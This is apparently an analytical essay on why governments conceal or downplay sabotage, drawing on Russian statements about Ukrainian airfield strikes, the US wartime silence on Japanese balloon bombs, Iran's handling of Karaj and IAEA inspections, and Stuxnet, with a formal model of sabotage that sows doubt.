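On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from lorries it had brought close to Russian bomber bases. Russia's Defence Ministry acknowledged the attacks the same day. It said that Ukraine had targeted airfields in five regions and that "several aircraft" had caught fire (Burke, 2025, *Russia says Ukraine targeted airfields in drone strikes*).

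In the rest of its statement, the ministry used all three strategies from the Gulf study. It called the operation a terrorist attack and claimed that its forces had repelled the drones in the Ivanovo, Ryazan and Amur regions. It also reported that firefighters had put out the fires, nobody had been hurt and the authorities had detained some of the participants. OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, concluded in *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) that the ministry had played down the importance and effects of the attacks. A few days later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the aircraft were damaged but not destroyed and that Russia would restore them.

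SBU head Vasyl Malyuk claimed that the operation had destroyed 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. A source had earlier given the BBC a preliminary figure of $2 billion. NATO estimated that the operation had destroyed between 10 and 13 aircraft and damaged about 40, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). American officials gave Reuters an estimate of about 20 aircraft hit, half of them destroyed.

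The Ukrainian and NATO figures are closer than they look, because 41 is a plausible count of the aircraft the drones hit, though too high for the number they destroyed. The ministry's "several" is also not very far below NATO's minimum of ten. Its account was misleading mostly because it did not say that the aircraft were strategic bombers. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, so it cannot easily replace one.

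### Strikes in 2026

In July 2026 the Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had foiled plans for large attacks on two distant air bases, Shagol in the Urals and Ukrainka in the far east. Blasting News' *Droni ucraini attaccano base aerea russa a Engels* (2026) reports the FSB's claim that Ukrainian agents planned to bring in drones and containers by balloon. Days later, Ukrainian drones set fire to part of the Engels base. Commercial satellite images from 19 July showed a destroyed Tu-95, according to Mondo's *Satelitski snimci potvrdili, Putin će biti bijesan* (2026) and Dagens' *Russian Tu-95 bomber destroyed in Ukrainian attack on Engels air base*. Neither article quotes a Russian statement about the aircraft.

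On 25 November 2026 Ukraine said it had disabled five aircraft at Savasleyka, a base east of Moscow for MiG-31 jets that launch hypersonic missiles. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says it struck a major Russian air base, damaging five planes* reported that Russia did not immediately comment. The same night, Ukrainian drones attacked two oil refineries in the Samara region. The regional governor publicly called that attack "a true ordeal" and reported one death and power cuts. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Claims Airfield Strike Damaged Five Russian Warplanes* adds that President Vladimir Putin had recently discussed the strikes on energy sites himself, saying that the fuel market had avoided "critical damage" and that Russia would "inevitably" retaliate.

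The Russian, Ukrainian and independent figures for aircraft differ as follows.

| Attack | Ukrainian count | Russian count | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saki, 9 August 2022 | 9 destroyed | None damaged | Satellite images: at least 7 destroyed |
| Engels and Dyagilevo, 5 December 2022 | No official count at the time | 2 slightly damaged | 2 Tu-95s reportedly damaged at Engels (Telegrafi) |
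| Five bases, 1 June 2025 | 41 destroyed | "Several" caught fire | NATO: 10 to 13 destroyed, about 40 damaged (Novaya Gazeta Europe) |
| Engels, July 2026 | 1 Tu-95 destroyed | No figure in the press reports | Satellite images: 1 Tu-95 destroyed (Dagens; Mondo) |
| Savasleyka, 25 November 2026 | 5 damaged | No immediate comment | None in the first reports |

Totals for the whole war are less certain. The Oryx project, which counts only losses it can confirm from images, had recorded at least ten Tu-95s by July 2026, according to Mondo. UNN's *British intelligence showed the destroyed Russian military airfield* (2026) reported that in October the British Defence Ministry put Russia's losses since February 2022 at more than 100 combat aircraft. Defence24's *Another dark chapter for Russian aviation* (2026) cites a tally of 40 aircraft lost or damaged between September and mid-November 2026,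 but notes that photographs exist for only a minority and that some of the aircraft may have been out of service for years.

Some Russian accidents are real, and a country with many real accidents can more easily invent another. The British ministry's report also says that a Tu-95 crashed on a training flight on 29 September 2026 after several of its engines failed. That December, an explosion killed five people at the Sarov nuclear weapons centre, and Russia's official inquiry blamed a charge that detonated spontaneously.

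### Why Russia admits some attacks at once

Prestige cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia publicly acknowledged the attack on its bridge to Crimea, which symbolised its hold on the peninsula and which Putin had opened himself in 2018. When a lorry bomb brought down part of the road on 8 October 2022, Russian investigators said the same day that a lorry had exploded. The next day, Putin blamed Ukraine's secret services and called the bombing an act of terrorism. The day after that, Russia fired missiles at cities across Ukraine, and Putin presented the barrage as a response.

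Drivers and residents watched the bridge burn, and security cameras filmed the blast. In June 2025 bystanders filmed drones rising out of parked lorries. By contrast, the sailors on the *Moskva* were the only Russians close enough to know what had hit it, and crowds at Saki saw the explosions but not their cause. The ministry could therefore blame an accident for the *Moskva* or Saki losses more safely than for the bridge or the drones.

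The ministry follows a similar rule when it describes damage. People living near an air base can see drones and smoke but usually cannot count the wrecked bombers behind the fence, so the ministry admits the attack and says little about the aircraft. A burning refinery, by contrast, can be seen by a whole city. This difference would explain why officials spoke about Samara but not Savasleyka on the same night in 2026.

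The Russian government can also gain more from admitting some attacks than others. If civilians have died, officials can present Russia as the victim and call for unity. That is harder to do when the losses are bombers that had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities. Putin seemed to draw this distinction in June 2025. In televised remarks three days after the raid on the bomber bases, he described explosions that had brought down railway bridges and killed passengers as terrorism, but he did not mention the bombers. That same day he told President Donald Trump by telephone that he would have to respond to the attack on the airfields, according to Trump.

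The Defence Ministry was more open, and on 6 June it described a night of strikes on Ukraine as its response to "terrorist acts". Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia claims nighttime strikes on Ukraine were retaliation for Operation Spider's Web* (2025) links the statement to the raid. Ukraine's air force reported 452 drones and missiles that night. Russia could thus justify retaliation by citing an attack it had downplayed, although it had launched large raids before the operation and might have launched this one anyway.

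Timing also explains part of the pattern, but not all of it. In April 2022 few Russians expected Ukraine to sink a cruiser, whereas by 2025 they had lived with drone attacks for years, and each admission had made the next less shocking. But the government had already admitted the attacks on the bridge and the depot at Maiske in 2022, and it was still silent about aircraft in late 2026.

### Fear of the nuclear doctrine

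Russia may have another reason to downplay attacks on its bombers and radars. In June 2020 it published the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons, including an enemy attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. Russia kept that condition when it revised the doctrine in November 2024, and added that it would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

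Ukraine has no nuclear weapons but receives help from countries that do. A full official account of the damage at Armavir or the bomber bases would therefore raise the question of whether Russia's condition had been met. If Putin then did nothing, foreign governments might take his other nuclear threats less seriously. He can avoid the question by treating the damage as trivial. Calling the attackers terrorists may also help, because it makes the raid sound like a crime instead of an act of war against Russia's nuclear forces.

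This explanation fits the case of the radars best. They have an obvious role in any nuclear response, and the Defence Ministry said nothing about the damage even though satellite images had shown it. Rogozin's outburst shows the kind of argument an official admission might have encouraged.

Fear of Russia's nuclear doctrine is a less convincing explanation elsewhere. The doctrine says when Russia may use nuclear weapons but leaves the decision to the president, so an admission would not have obliged him to use them. The ministry lied most boldly about the *Moskva* and the aircraft at Saki, which were not part of Russia's early-warning system or strategic bomber force. It was more truthful about the 2025 raid on the nuclear bombers. If fear of the doctrine had governed its statements, the reverse would have been more likely. Russian officials also use the word "terrorism" for attacks unrelated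 to nuclear forces, including the bombing of the bridge and the sinking of the *Moskva*.

Prestige therefore explains the false accidents of 2022 better than the doctrine does. In the case of the bombers, both motives lead to the same behaviour, and nothing Russia has said publicly shows which one it acted on. The doctrine also involves a kind of prestige, because a leader who ignores his own nuclear warning loses credibility abroad.

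### Whether Russians believed the official accounts

Direct evidence of what Russians believed is scarce. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, regularly asks whether people support the actions of the armed forces in Ukraine. About 81 per cent said yes in March 2022, 74 per cent in late April, after the *Moskva* sank, and 77 per cent in May. The dip is small, and Russia's retreat from around Kyiv could equally explain it. The answers also do not show what people thought had happened to the ship. Someone could disbelieve the ministry and still support the war, perhaps more strongly because they thought Ukraine had killed the sailors.

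Russians also have good reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger. A law of March 2022 punishes "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. A Moscow court sentenced Solim Kamina to eight years in 2025, partly over a post about a Russian missile strike on a block of flats, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow man sentenced to 8 years in prison for anti-war post* (2025).

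Early in the war, the political scientists Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used a list experiment to reduce the effect of this fear on survey answers. Participants said how many statements on a list they agreed with, without saying which ones. Only some participants' lists included support for the war, so the difference between the groups' average answers gave an estimate of how many supported it. They found less support this way than when they asked directly. This suggests that ordinary polls overstate agreement with the government, but the experiment did not measure belief in any particular official account.

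Some Russians openly rejected the defense ministry's explanation for the sinking of the *Moskva*. Within days, Dmitry Shkrebets, whose son was a conscript on the ship, accused the authorities of lying. On state television, the film director Vladimir Bortko treated the loss as an attack on Russia and called it grounds for war. The ministry's explanation still gave officials and broadcasters a way to discuss the loss without crediting Ukraine.

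## The view that silence denies the attacker information

Ukraine soon knew that the *Moskva* had sunk, so Russia's story of a fire could not hide the result from it. Saboteurs often cannot confirm whether their attack worked. A bomb inside a guarded factory may fail to go off, and a virus may spread through computers that its makers cannot see. An honest public statement by the target would tell them what they had achieved. On this view, governments keep quiet about sabotage to deny the attacker that information, as armies do with their casualties.

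### What the saboteur needs to find out

The attacker needs to know whether the attack worked and how much damage it did. If it destroyed a thousand centrifuges, the attacker can wait, but if it destroyed only ten, another attack may be urgent. If it failed, the attacker needs to know why, in order to decide whether to build a better fuse or find a way in that the guards won't detect. The attacker also needs to know whether the target suspects or has caught any of its agents, because an agent under suspicion may need to flee and one already caught may be sending false reports.

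A target that says nothing withholds all of this and gains time. Its investigators can trace a delivery back through the suppliers before the culprits know anyone is looking. Baram also counts the chance to watch an unsuspecting intruder among the benefits of concealment. That chance is harder to get after a bombing, because everyone on the site hears the explosion and the target cannot pretend it noticed nothing. The target can still hide how much the explosion destroyed and how far the investigation has got.

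A target can also gain more by publicising sabotage that never happened than by staying silent. In December 1942 Germany parachuted Eddie Chapman, a British safe-breaker, into England to blow up the de Havilland aircraft factory at Hatfield. He gave himself up and went to work for MI5, the British security service. The following month, camouflage experts made the factory look wrecked from the air, and MI5 planted a story in the *Daily Express* about an explosion. German intelligence believed that Chapman had carried out the sabotage and took him back as a trusted agent.

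Silence can reveal information if the target uses it selectively. Suppose an attacker thinks it has an even chance of having succeeded. The target announces eight in ten of the attacks it foils, because they make it look competent, but only one in ten of those that succeed. It is therefore silent after 90 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures. An attacker that hears nothing can raise its estimate of success from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.55). To prevent this inference, the government must conceal foiled attacks at the same rate as successful ones.

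### The balloon bombs of 1945

The United States kept this kind of silence about Japanese balloon bombs for more than four months in 1945. Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released about 9,000 paper balloons, most of them carrying incendiary and explosive bombs, which high-altitude winds took across the Pacific in a few days. Americans found or sighted about 300. The Japanese army hoped to burn American forests and frighten the public, but it could not track the balloons all the way across the ocean.

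A few newspapers and magazines had already mentioned the balloons by 4 January 1945, when the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to stop. The request was voluntary, and nearly all of them complied. The military wanted to keep Japan from learning where the balloons were landing, because the locations would have shown its engineers how to adjust the ballast and the timing of the bombs. Meanwhile, American geologists studied sand from the ballast bags and traced it to likely beaches in Japan.

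Japan seems to have learned of only one balloon landing, in Montana, from a Chinese newspaper that reported it before the censors acted. Japanese propaganda broadcasts claimed great fires and heavy casualties, neither of which had happened. On 10 March 1945 a balloon hit a power line in Washington State and briefly cut the electricity to Hanford, where reactors were making plutonium for the first atomic bombs. Japan did not find out that it had accidentally disrupted the American atomic bomb program.

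Japan stopped the launches in April. Japanese officers said after the war that the lack of news from America had counted against the project, but American bombing had also damaged the hydrogen supply, and the strong winter winds were ending. The censorship probably helped end the launches, though nobody can say how much. Honest reporting might also have discouraged Japan, because the balloons did very little damage to forests that were wet or under snow. But it would have confirmed that the balloons could cross the ocean, and American officials feared that later ones might carry germs.

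The secrecy also left people living in the balloons' path without a warning. On 5 May 1945 a minister, Archie Mitchell, took his pregnant wife, Elsie, and five children who attended his church, aged 11 to 14, on a picnic near Bly, Oregon. While he was still at the car, the others found a balloon on the ground. Its bomb exploded and killed all six. Newspapers at first reported an explosion without giving the cause.

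On 22 May the War and Navy Departments publicly described the balloons and warned people not to touch them. The statement said that some had reached the western United States but did not list where they had landed. The government could have issued the same warning in January. Doing so would have revealed that balloons were arriving but kept their landing places secret, which was the more useful information. The launches had already ended by the time of the deaths at Bly, so the silence was no longer protecting anything, but American officials had no way of knowing that. In 1949 Congress voted the victims' families $20,000 in compensation.

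### The workshop at Karaj

Iran responded publicly to the attack of 23 June 2021 on a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iranian media reported the same day that the authorities had foiled sabotage against a building of the Atomic Energy Organization and that it had caused no damage. Foreign press reports described an attack by a small drone. Satellite images then showed damage to the roof. On 6 July a government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, blamed Israel and conceded limited damage.

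The IAEA had four cameras in the workshop. Since February 2021 Iran had kept the recordings, and it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. When inspectors examined the cameras in early September, they found one destroyed, with its storage unit missing, and another badly damaged. The agency had therefore lost part of its record of what the workshop had produced, even though the attack had supposedly failed.

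Iran then let the agency service its cameras elsewhere but refused to have new ones at Karaj. Iranian officials said an ongoing security and judicial investigation had to establish whether the saboteurs had used the cameras. Grossi called that idea absurd. The two sides agreed on 15 December to put cameras back. By then the IAEA had offered Iran a sample camera to examine, and Western governments were threatening to call an emergency meeting of the agency's board.

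A counterintelligence officer could reasonably want to take apart a foreign camera that had been running inside a secret workshop during an attack. But diplomats said in November 2021 that Iran had resumed making centrifuge parts at Karaj in late August, so for months the investigation kept inspectors from seeing how many parts the workshop was making. That would have been useful to Iran even if the investigators had never suspected the cameras.

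Iran took at least one expensive precaution. In early 2022 it moved the work from Karaj to Isfahan and Natanz, and its Atomic Energy Organization said the attack had made the move necessary. This suggests the fear of another attack was real. But that fear doesn't explain Iran's initial claim that there was no damage, which could hardly have fooled an attacker with access to satellite images. The claim makes more sense as an attempt to reassure Iranians.

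### Explosives in purchased equipment

In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's vice-president for strategic affairs, told an interviewer that the Atomic Energy Organization had bought a platform for centrifuges and found explosives hidden inside it. Iran had apparently stopped the attempted sabotage. Zarif did not give a date or name the supplier, and no outside body has publicly confirmed the story.

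Zarif's point was that sanctions prevent Iran from buying such equipment directly from the manufacturer, so it relies on chains of middlemen, and an enemy needs to compromise only one of them. His audience had in mind the pagers that Hezbollah had bought through intermediaries, which had exploded across Lebanon four months earlier.

If Zarif's account is true, keeping quiet about the discovery would have left the saboteurs waiting for an explosion that never came, without knowing whether the fuse had failed, the platform was still in a warehouse, or Iranian technicians had found the charge. Iranian agents could meanwhile have placed another order with the same middleman to see where the goods came from, though Zarif did not say whether they did.

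Iran has sometimes publicized sabotage attempts. In September 2012 a senior member of parliament, Alaeddin Boroujerdi, announced that Iran had found explosives in equipment bought for its nuclear program, and he accused the German company Siemens of supplying the equipment. Siemens denied doing any business with the program. Such an announcement lets saboteurs know they should abandon the supply route and gives their middlemen time to disappear. Zarif may have been describing the same discovery or a later one. If a government sometimes boasts about foiled attacks, its enemies have reason to draw conclusions when it stays silent.

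### Inspectors' access since June 2025

Israel and the United States openly bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025, so Iran could not hide the attack, though it could still hide the extent of the damage. American estimates differed. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the setback at a few months, while the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild some sites. Iranian officials also contradicted each other. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the United States had achieved nothing significant, whereas Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the damage serious.

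Iran's parliament voted that month to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the resulting law bars inspectors from nuclear sites unless the Supreme National Security Council approves. An agreement in Cairo in September 2025 would have let them return, but it collapsed after the United Nations reimposed sanctions. In August 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said Washington and Israel wanted the bombed facilities inspected because "they want to see what happened to these sites" as a result of their own military operations.

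Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi repeated the charge in November. He said the agency's request was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to the Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026).

The claim about information is plausible. After the bombing, the IAEA turned to commercial satellite images, and by February 2026 it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the agency told its members it could not establish the purpose of activity at Natanz and Fordow without going there. An inspector inside an underground hall could see whether the centrifuges had survived, which the planners of another strike would want to know.

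Iran has also accused the agency of passing sensitive information about the sites to Israel, according to TRT World's *UN atomic watchdog has 'no right' to inspect nuclear sites*. There is no public proof of this, but the fear has a precedent. American newspapers reported in 1999 that United States intelligence had used another UN inspection body's equipment to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

The IAEA's findings do not stay secret for long, even without spies. In November 2026 Iran wrote to the agency about a new American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed the need for confidentiality. The agency described the letter in a confidential report to member states. The Associated Press saw the report the day it went out, and the Los Angeles Times published the AP's story as *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

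The IAEA bases its case for access on uranium, whatever else its inspectors might see. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. The agency estimates that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency should normally check such material every month but has not checked this stock since June 2025. Grossi told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material is (IAEA, 2026).

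The IAEA also sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out, according to France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The four countries added that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA itself is a little more accommodating. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and proposed that inspectors return gradually.

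For a while Iran treated bombed and undamaged sites differently. By January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had spared, Grossi said in The Straits Times' *Iran*. Another American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February, and the agency stopped all inspections that month because of the fighting. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in early June. Later that month, after an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen". Gharibabadi denied any such plan the same day, according to Sinico's (2026) live coverage, *Iranian nuclear inspections 'going to happen,' IAEA head*.

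Gharibabadi's denial has held so far. On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Bushehr was the only place the IAEA had inspected in the previous quarter. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

The wish to hide bomb damage from an attacker cannot explain everything Iran is withholding. Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the 2025 war. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began but never went, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran may fear that disclosing the location would show an attacker where to aim and invite another strike.

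The same is true of the missing uranium, for which the innocent and guilty explanations are especially hard to tell apart. A government would conceal its location whether it wanted to protect the uranium from bombs or planned to make weapons with it. Grossi has said he believes the uranium is still where it was during the 2025 war, but his inspectors cannot confirm this.

### Telling an investigation from an excuse

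An embarrassed government can always say it is still investigating. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and it has no obvious time limit. When Iran cited "security considerations" after the Natanz explosion of July 2020, it could have been taking a real precaution or putting off an awkward admission.

Arrests are some evidence of a real investigation only if they lead to a trial or to facts that others can check. A government can arrest scapegoats, and after Stuxnet Iran announced the arrest of "nuclear spies" without showing that they had anything to do with the virus. A change of suppliers is harder to fake because it costs money and delays work. But outsiders may not see the change for years, and an investigator might deliberately keep using a compromised supplier for a while. The absence of arrests or new suppliers early on is therefore only weak evidence that no investigation is under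 way.

A full account after the danger has passed is better evidence that a state kept silent to deny the attacker information. The United States disclosed the balloon attacks while it was still at war with Japan, and the details came out later. Iran has never published a comparable account of Karaj, although it moved the work elsewhere long ago and the old workshop no longer needs the same protection. Zarif's disclosure was too brief to settle the question, and he made it for a political purpose.

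Knowing who lacked the hidden information also helps identify whom the government was hiding it from. Japan did not know where its balloons had landed, so American silence plausibly kept that information from the enemy. Israel could see the roof at Karaj in a photograph, so Iran's claim of no damage was more likely aimed at the Iranian public. The underground halls at Natanz and Fordow are an intermediate case. The attackers have probably learned a good deal about their condition by other means, but would still value an inspector's report.

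Iran's conditions for reopening the sites are a further clue. In January 2026 Eslami cited environmental risks and the lack of a protocol for inspecting bombed sites. In June Gharibabadi demanded a final agreement and the lifting of sanctions, and in November he added a permanent end to the war. On 29 November Eslami said the IAEA must first condemn the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

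An end to the war would make damage assessment less dangerous to Iran, since nobody would be planning the next strike. But a condemnation or the lifting of sanctions would not stop inspectors from recording which centrifuges had survived. Iran appears willing to reveal the damage in exchange for political concessions, so it is also using access to the sites to bargain.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes Grossi as telling the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. If he is right, Iran's enemies already know that the bombed plants will not be running again soon. They know much less about the uranium, which Iran has the strongest reasons to conceal.

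## The view that targets often do not know what happened

In about 2008 the engineers at Natanz did not know that they were under attack, whereas the explanations so far assume that the target knows. Their centrifuges were an old and fragile design, and operators could expect to lose up to ten per cent of them in normal use. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) puts the real failure rate at perhaps more than 20 per cent. The monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong, so the engineers could not tell whether the failures came from bad parts, bad design or sabotage.

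A government that does not know its program was sabotaged may blame technical trouble in good faith, and outsiders who later learn of the sabotage may mistake this error for a cover story.

Sabotage of a difficult program is easy to mistake for ordinary failure, because such programs often go wrong on their own. A saboteur who imitates the usual faults can continue for years. Vićić and colleagues point out that Soviet saboteurs tried to make damage to bridges and other infrastructure look accidental. Computers have made sabotage easier to disguise, because malware can damage a machine and also falsify its readings. A failed AI training run might be as hard to explain as a broken centrifuge.

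### How Stuxnet hid its damage

The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to arrive on a removable drive. An employee with an infected personal computer could have carried it in without knowing. Once inside, the worm searched for and took over a particular kind of Siemens controller that governed the speed of the centrifuge motors.

The worm then did very little most of the time. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe the pattern using the security company Symantec's analysis of the code. The worm sped up the motors for about 15 minutes, let them run normally for almost four weeks, slowed them drastically for 50 minutes, and then waited again. The highest speed in its instructions was close to the speed at which a centrifuge's aluminium rotor flies apart. During each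 attack, the worm gave operators false data and switched off the warnings that would have told them about the change of speed.

Some machines would have broken and others survived, as also happened when Iranian workshops made a part badly. The plant's design also helped disguise the losses. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that it had built the plant so that technicians could replace them quickly.

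Iranian managers first blamed faulty parts and their own staff. They shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists, as the attackers had hoped. One participant in the operation later said that destroying everything at once would not have looked like incompetence and would have let the Iranians work out what had happened.

Much of this account comes from American officials who spoke to the journalist David Sanger. Iran Times, summarising his 2012 book, quotes them as saying, "We soon discovered they fired people." The dismissals are less well documented than the broken centrifuges. The officials had an obvious reason to present their deception as a success, and Iran does not seem to have published its own version.

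### What Iran admitted, and when

A Belarusian security company discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. According to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a programming error had let it escape from Natanz and spread around the world. The article reprints Sanger's report that the United States and Israel had developed the worm.

Iran's first detailed public statements came in late September and mostly concerned the wrong site. Mahmoud Jafari, the manager of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, confirmed that the worm had infected employees' personal computers but said the plant's main systems were undamaged. Mahmoud Liaii, an official at the industry ministry, said it had reached 30,000 computer systems. The Hindu quotes him as saying it was designed to "transfer data about production lines", which would make it a tool for spying. The Independent reported that the telecommunications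 minister, Reza Taqipour, denied that the worm had seriously damaged government systems.

In early October the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, announced the arrest of several alleged "nuclear spies".

On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization, said Westerners had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". He claimed that Iranian experts had caught it at exactly the point it was trying to penetrate and had kept it from harming any equipment.

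President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him six days later, saying at a press conference on 29 November that enemies had used software installed in electronic parts to create problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Salon's *Iran President* called this the first Iranian confirmation that the worm had affected centrifuges. Ahmadinejad blamed Israel and the West and said that Iranian specialists had solved the problem. *Computer Malware Sabotaged Uranium Centrifuges* (Zetter, 2010) noted that he did not name Natanz. Attackers on motorcycles had killed one Iranian nuclear scientist and wounded another in Tehran that same day, and Ahmadinejad was already blaming the same enemies for the killing.

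Iran became more specific in April 2011, when Gholamreza Jalali, the head of the Passive Defense Organization, said investigators had traced the worm to the United States and Israel. He also accused Siemens of giving the worm's makers information about the control software.

### What the inspectors counted

The IAEA counted centrifuges at Natanz throughout. Its quarterly reports listed them by cascade, a linked group that at Natanz contained 164 machines. Albright and colleagues found the clearest signs of trouble in module A26, a hall section of 18 cascades. In the table below, a cascade "under vacuum" was usually spinning but contained no uranium.

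| IAEA report | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | None |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | None |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | None |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak. Their figure is lower than 1,804, presumably because not every disconnected centrifuge was broken. Six of the module's cascades were still out of use in August 2010.

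The rest of the plant produced more enriched uranium that same winter, and its output stayed up, although it remained far below what the machines should have achieved. Anyone who looked only at production would have seen the plant improving.

Albright and colleagues treated Stuxnet as a possible cause of the centrifuge failures, not a proven one. They also considered whether Iran had built this module badly, but the earlier module had run fairly well, and bad construction would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. The evidence for Stuxnet included a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz in its code, the same figure that a foreign official had given the institute for Iran's centrifuges in 2008. But the researchers could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor drive that the worm attacked, and even the IAEA did not know which drives were there. Other safety systems might also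 have saved some of the centrifuges.

The dates in Sanger's account are hard to reconcile with what the IAEA saw. According to Iran Times, the American controllers ordered the destruction of about a thousand centrifuges only when the worm was about to be exposed. This would put the losses in the summer of 2010, months after the IAEA had seen the disconnected cascades. Either the officials misremembered the order of events or the two accounts describe different losses.

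### Which statements were honest mistakes

Iran appears to have stayed silent before June 2010 because it did not know its program was being sabotaged. The best evidence is that its managers, in private, reportedly sacked centrifuge experts for incompetence. A government hiding sabotage it knew about could still hunt for the saboteur, and would have little reason to sack its own experts.

Iran probably had not detected the worm by the middle of 2009, although Salehi claimed to have caught it at the point of entry. If it had, its silence over the following year was concealment. But Iran is unlikely to have knowingly let the worm break a thousand centrifuges the next winter, or left it on the computers of its power plant staff. Salehi more likely worked out the date of the infection afterwards.

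Iran had some reason to suspect sabotage. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish-made motor drives at Natanz's pilot plant. If Iranian officials knew about the tampering, they should have considered sabotage when the larger plant began to fail. But they might also have looked for more tampered hardware instead of a virus.

Liaii's description of a spying program was probably a mistake too. World Nuclear News' *Bushehr unaffected by computer virus* (2010) reported that foreign observers were still speculating that week about whether the worm was meant for sabotage or espionage. The denials about Bushehr may have been true, since the worm was built to break centrifuges and a power plant has none. The denials also spared officials from discussing Natanz, but the officials' statements in September do not show whether they were avoiding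 the subject or had not yet connected the worm to Natanz.

Salehi's statement of 23 November is much harder to excuse. By then Symantec had published its finding that the worm attacked high-speed motors, and Iran had just briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. As head of the organization that ran the plant, Salehi must have known about the disconnected cascades. He may still have doubted that the worm was responsible, but he had no basis for saying it had done no harm.

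Ahmadinejad downplayed the attack. He acknowledged it and blamed somebody for it, but "a limited number" could mean ten centrifuges or a thousand. His reference to software in electronic parts may have been a muddled description of the worm or a reference to the older tampering.

Iran's admissions about Stuxnet generally came after foreign researchers had published the same information. The government may have been learning about the attack from the same reports as everyone else, which better fits its behavior in September, or admitting only what it could no longer deny, which better fits November. Ignorance therefore explains Iran's long silence, but not its false reassurance, which came after it had learned enough to know better.

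### Sabotage meant to create doubt

The attackers wanted the failures to make Iranian engineers feel stupid. Vićić and colleagues built a mathematical model of this aim, in which one state wants another to abandon a project and secretly makes the project look less promising than it is. They leave out physical damage to isolate the effect of the doubt.

In the model, the target does not know its project's real chance of success. It sees only a reading, such as the results of its tests. If nobody interferes, the reading equals the real chance, *b*. An attack of strength *γ* divides the reading by 1 + *γ*, so an attack of strength 1 halves it.

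The target also faces sanctions. If it abandons the project, it neither gains nor loses anything. If it continues, it loses *S* to sanctions and has some chance of a success worth *V*. A target that does not suspect sabotage will therefore continue whenever its reading is above *S*/*V*.

A target that suspects interference will correct for it. The opponent is carrying out an attack if and only if it is good at such attacks, and the target does not know whether it is. If *s* is the probability the target assigns to an attack, it estimates success by multiplying the reading by 1 + *sγ*.

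In an invented example, success is worth 100 to the target and sanctions are a loss of 40, so the project is worth continuing if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. The real chance is 60 per cent, but an attack makes it look like 30. A target that sees a 10 per cent probability of interference raises its estimate to 33 per cent and gives up. One that sees a 50 per cent probability raises it to 45 per cent and continues. The estimate passes 40 per cent once the target thinks the probability of interference is above one in three. A target that is certain of the attack corrects its estimate to 60 per cent and continues as it would have without the attack.

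When a secret attack works, the target abandons a project that would probably have succeeded, and the attacker does not have to impose the sanctions it threatened. The attacker still needs the threat, because it cannot make a demand through an attack the target does not know about. The target's doubts about the project reduce what it expects to gain from continuing, and the threat of sanctions gives it a reason to stop.

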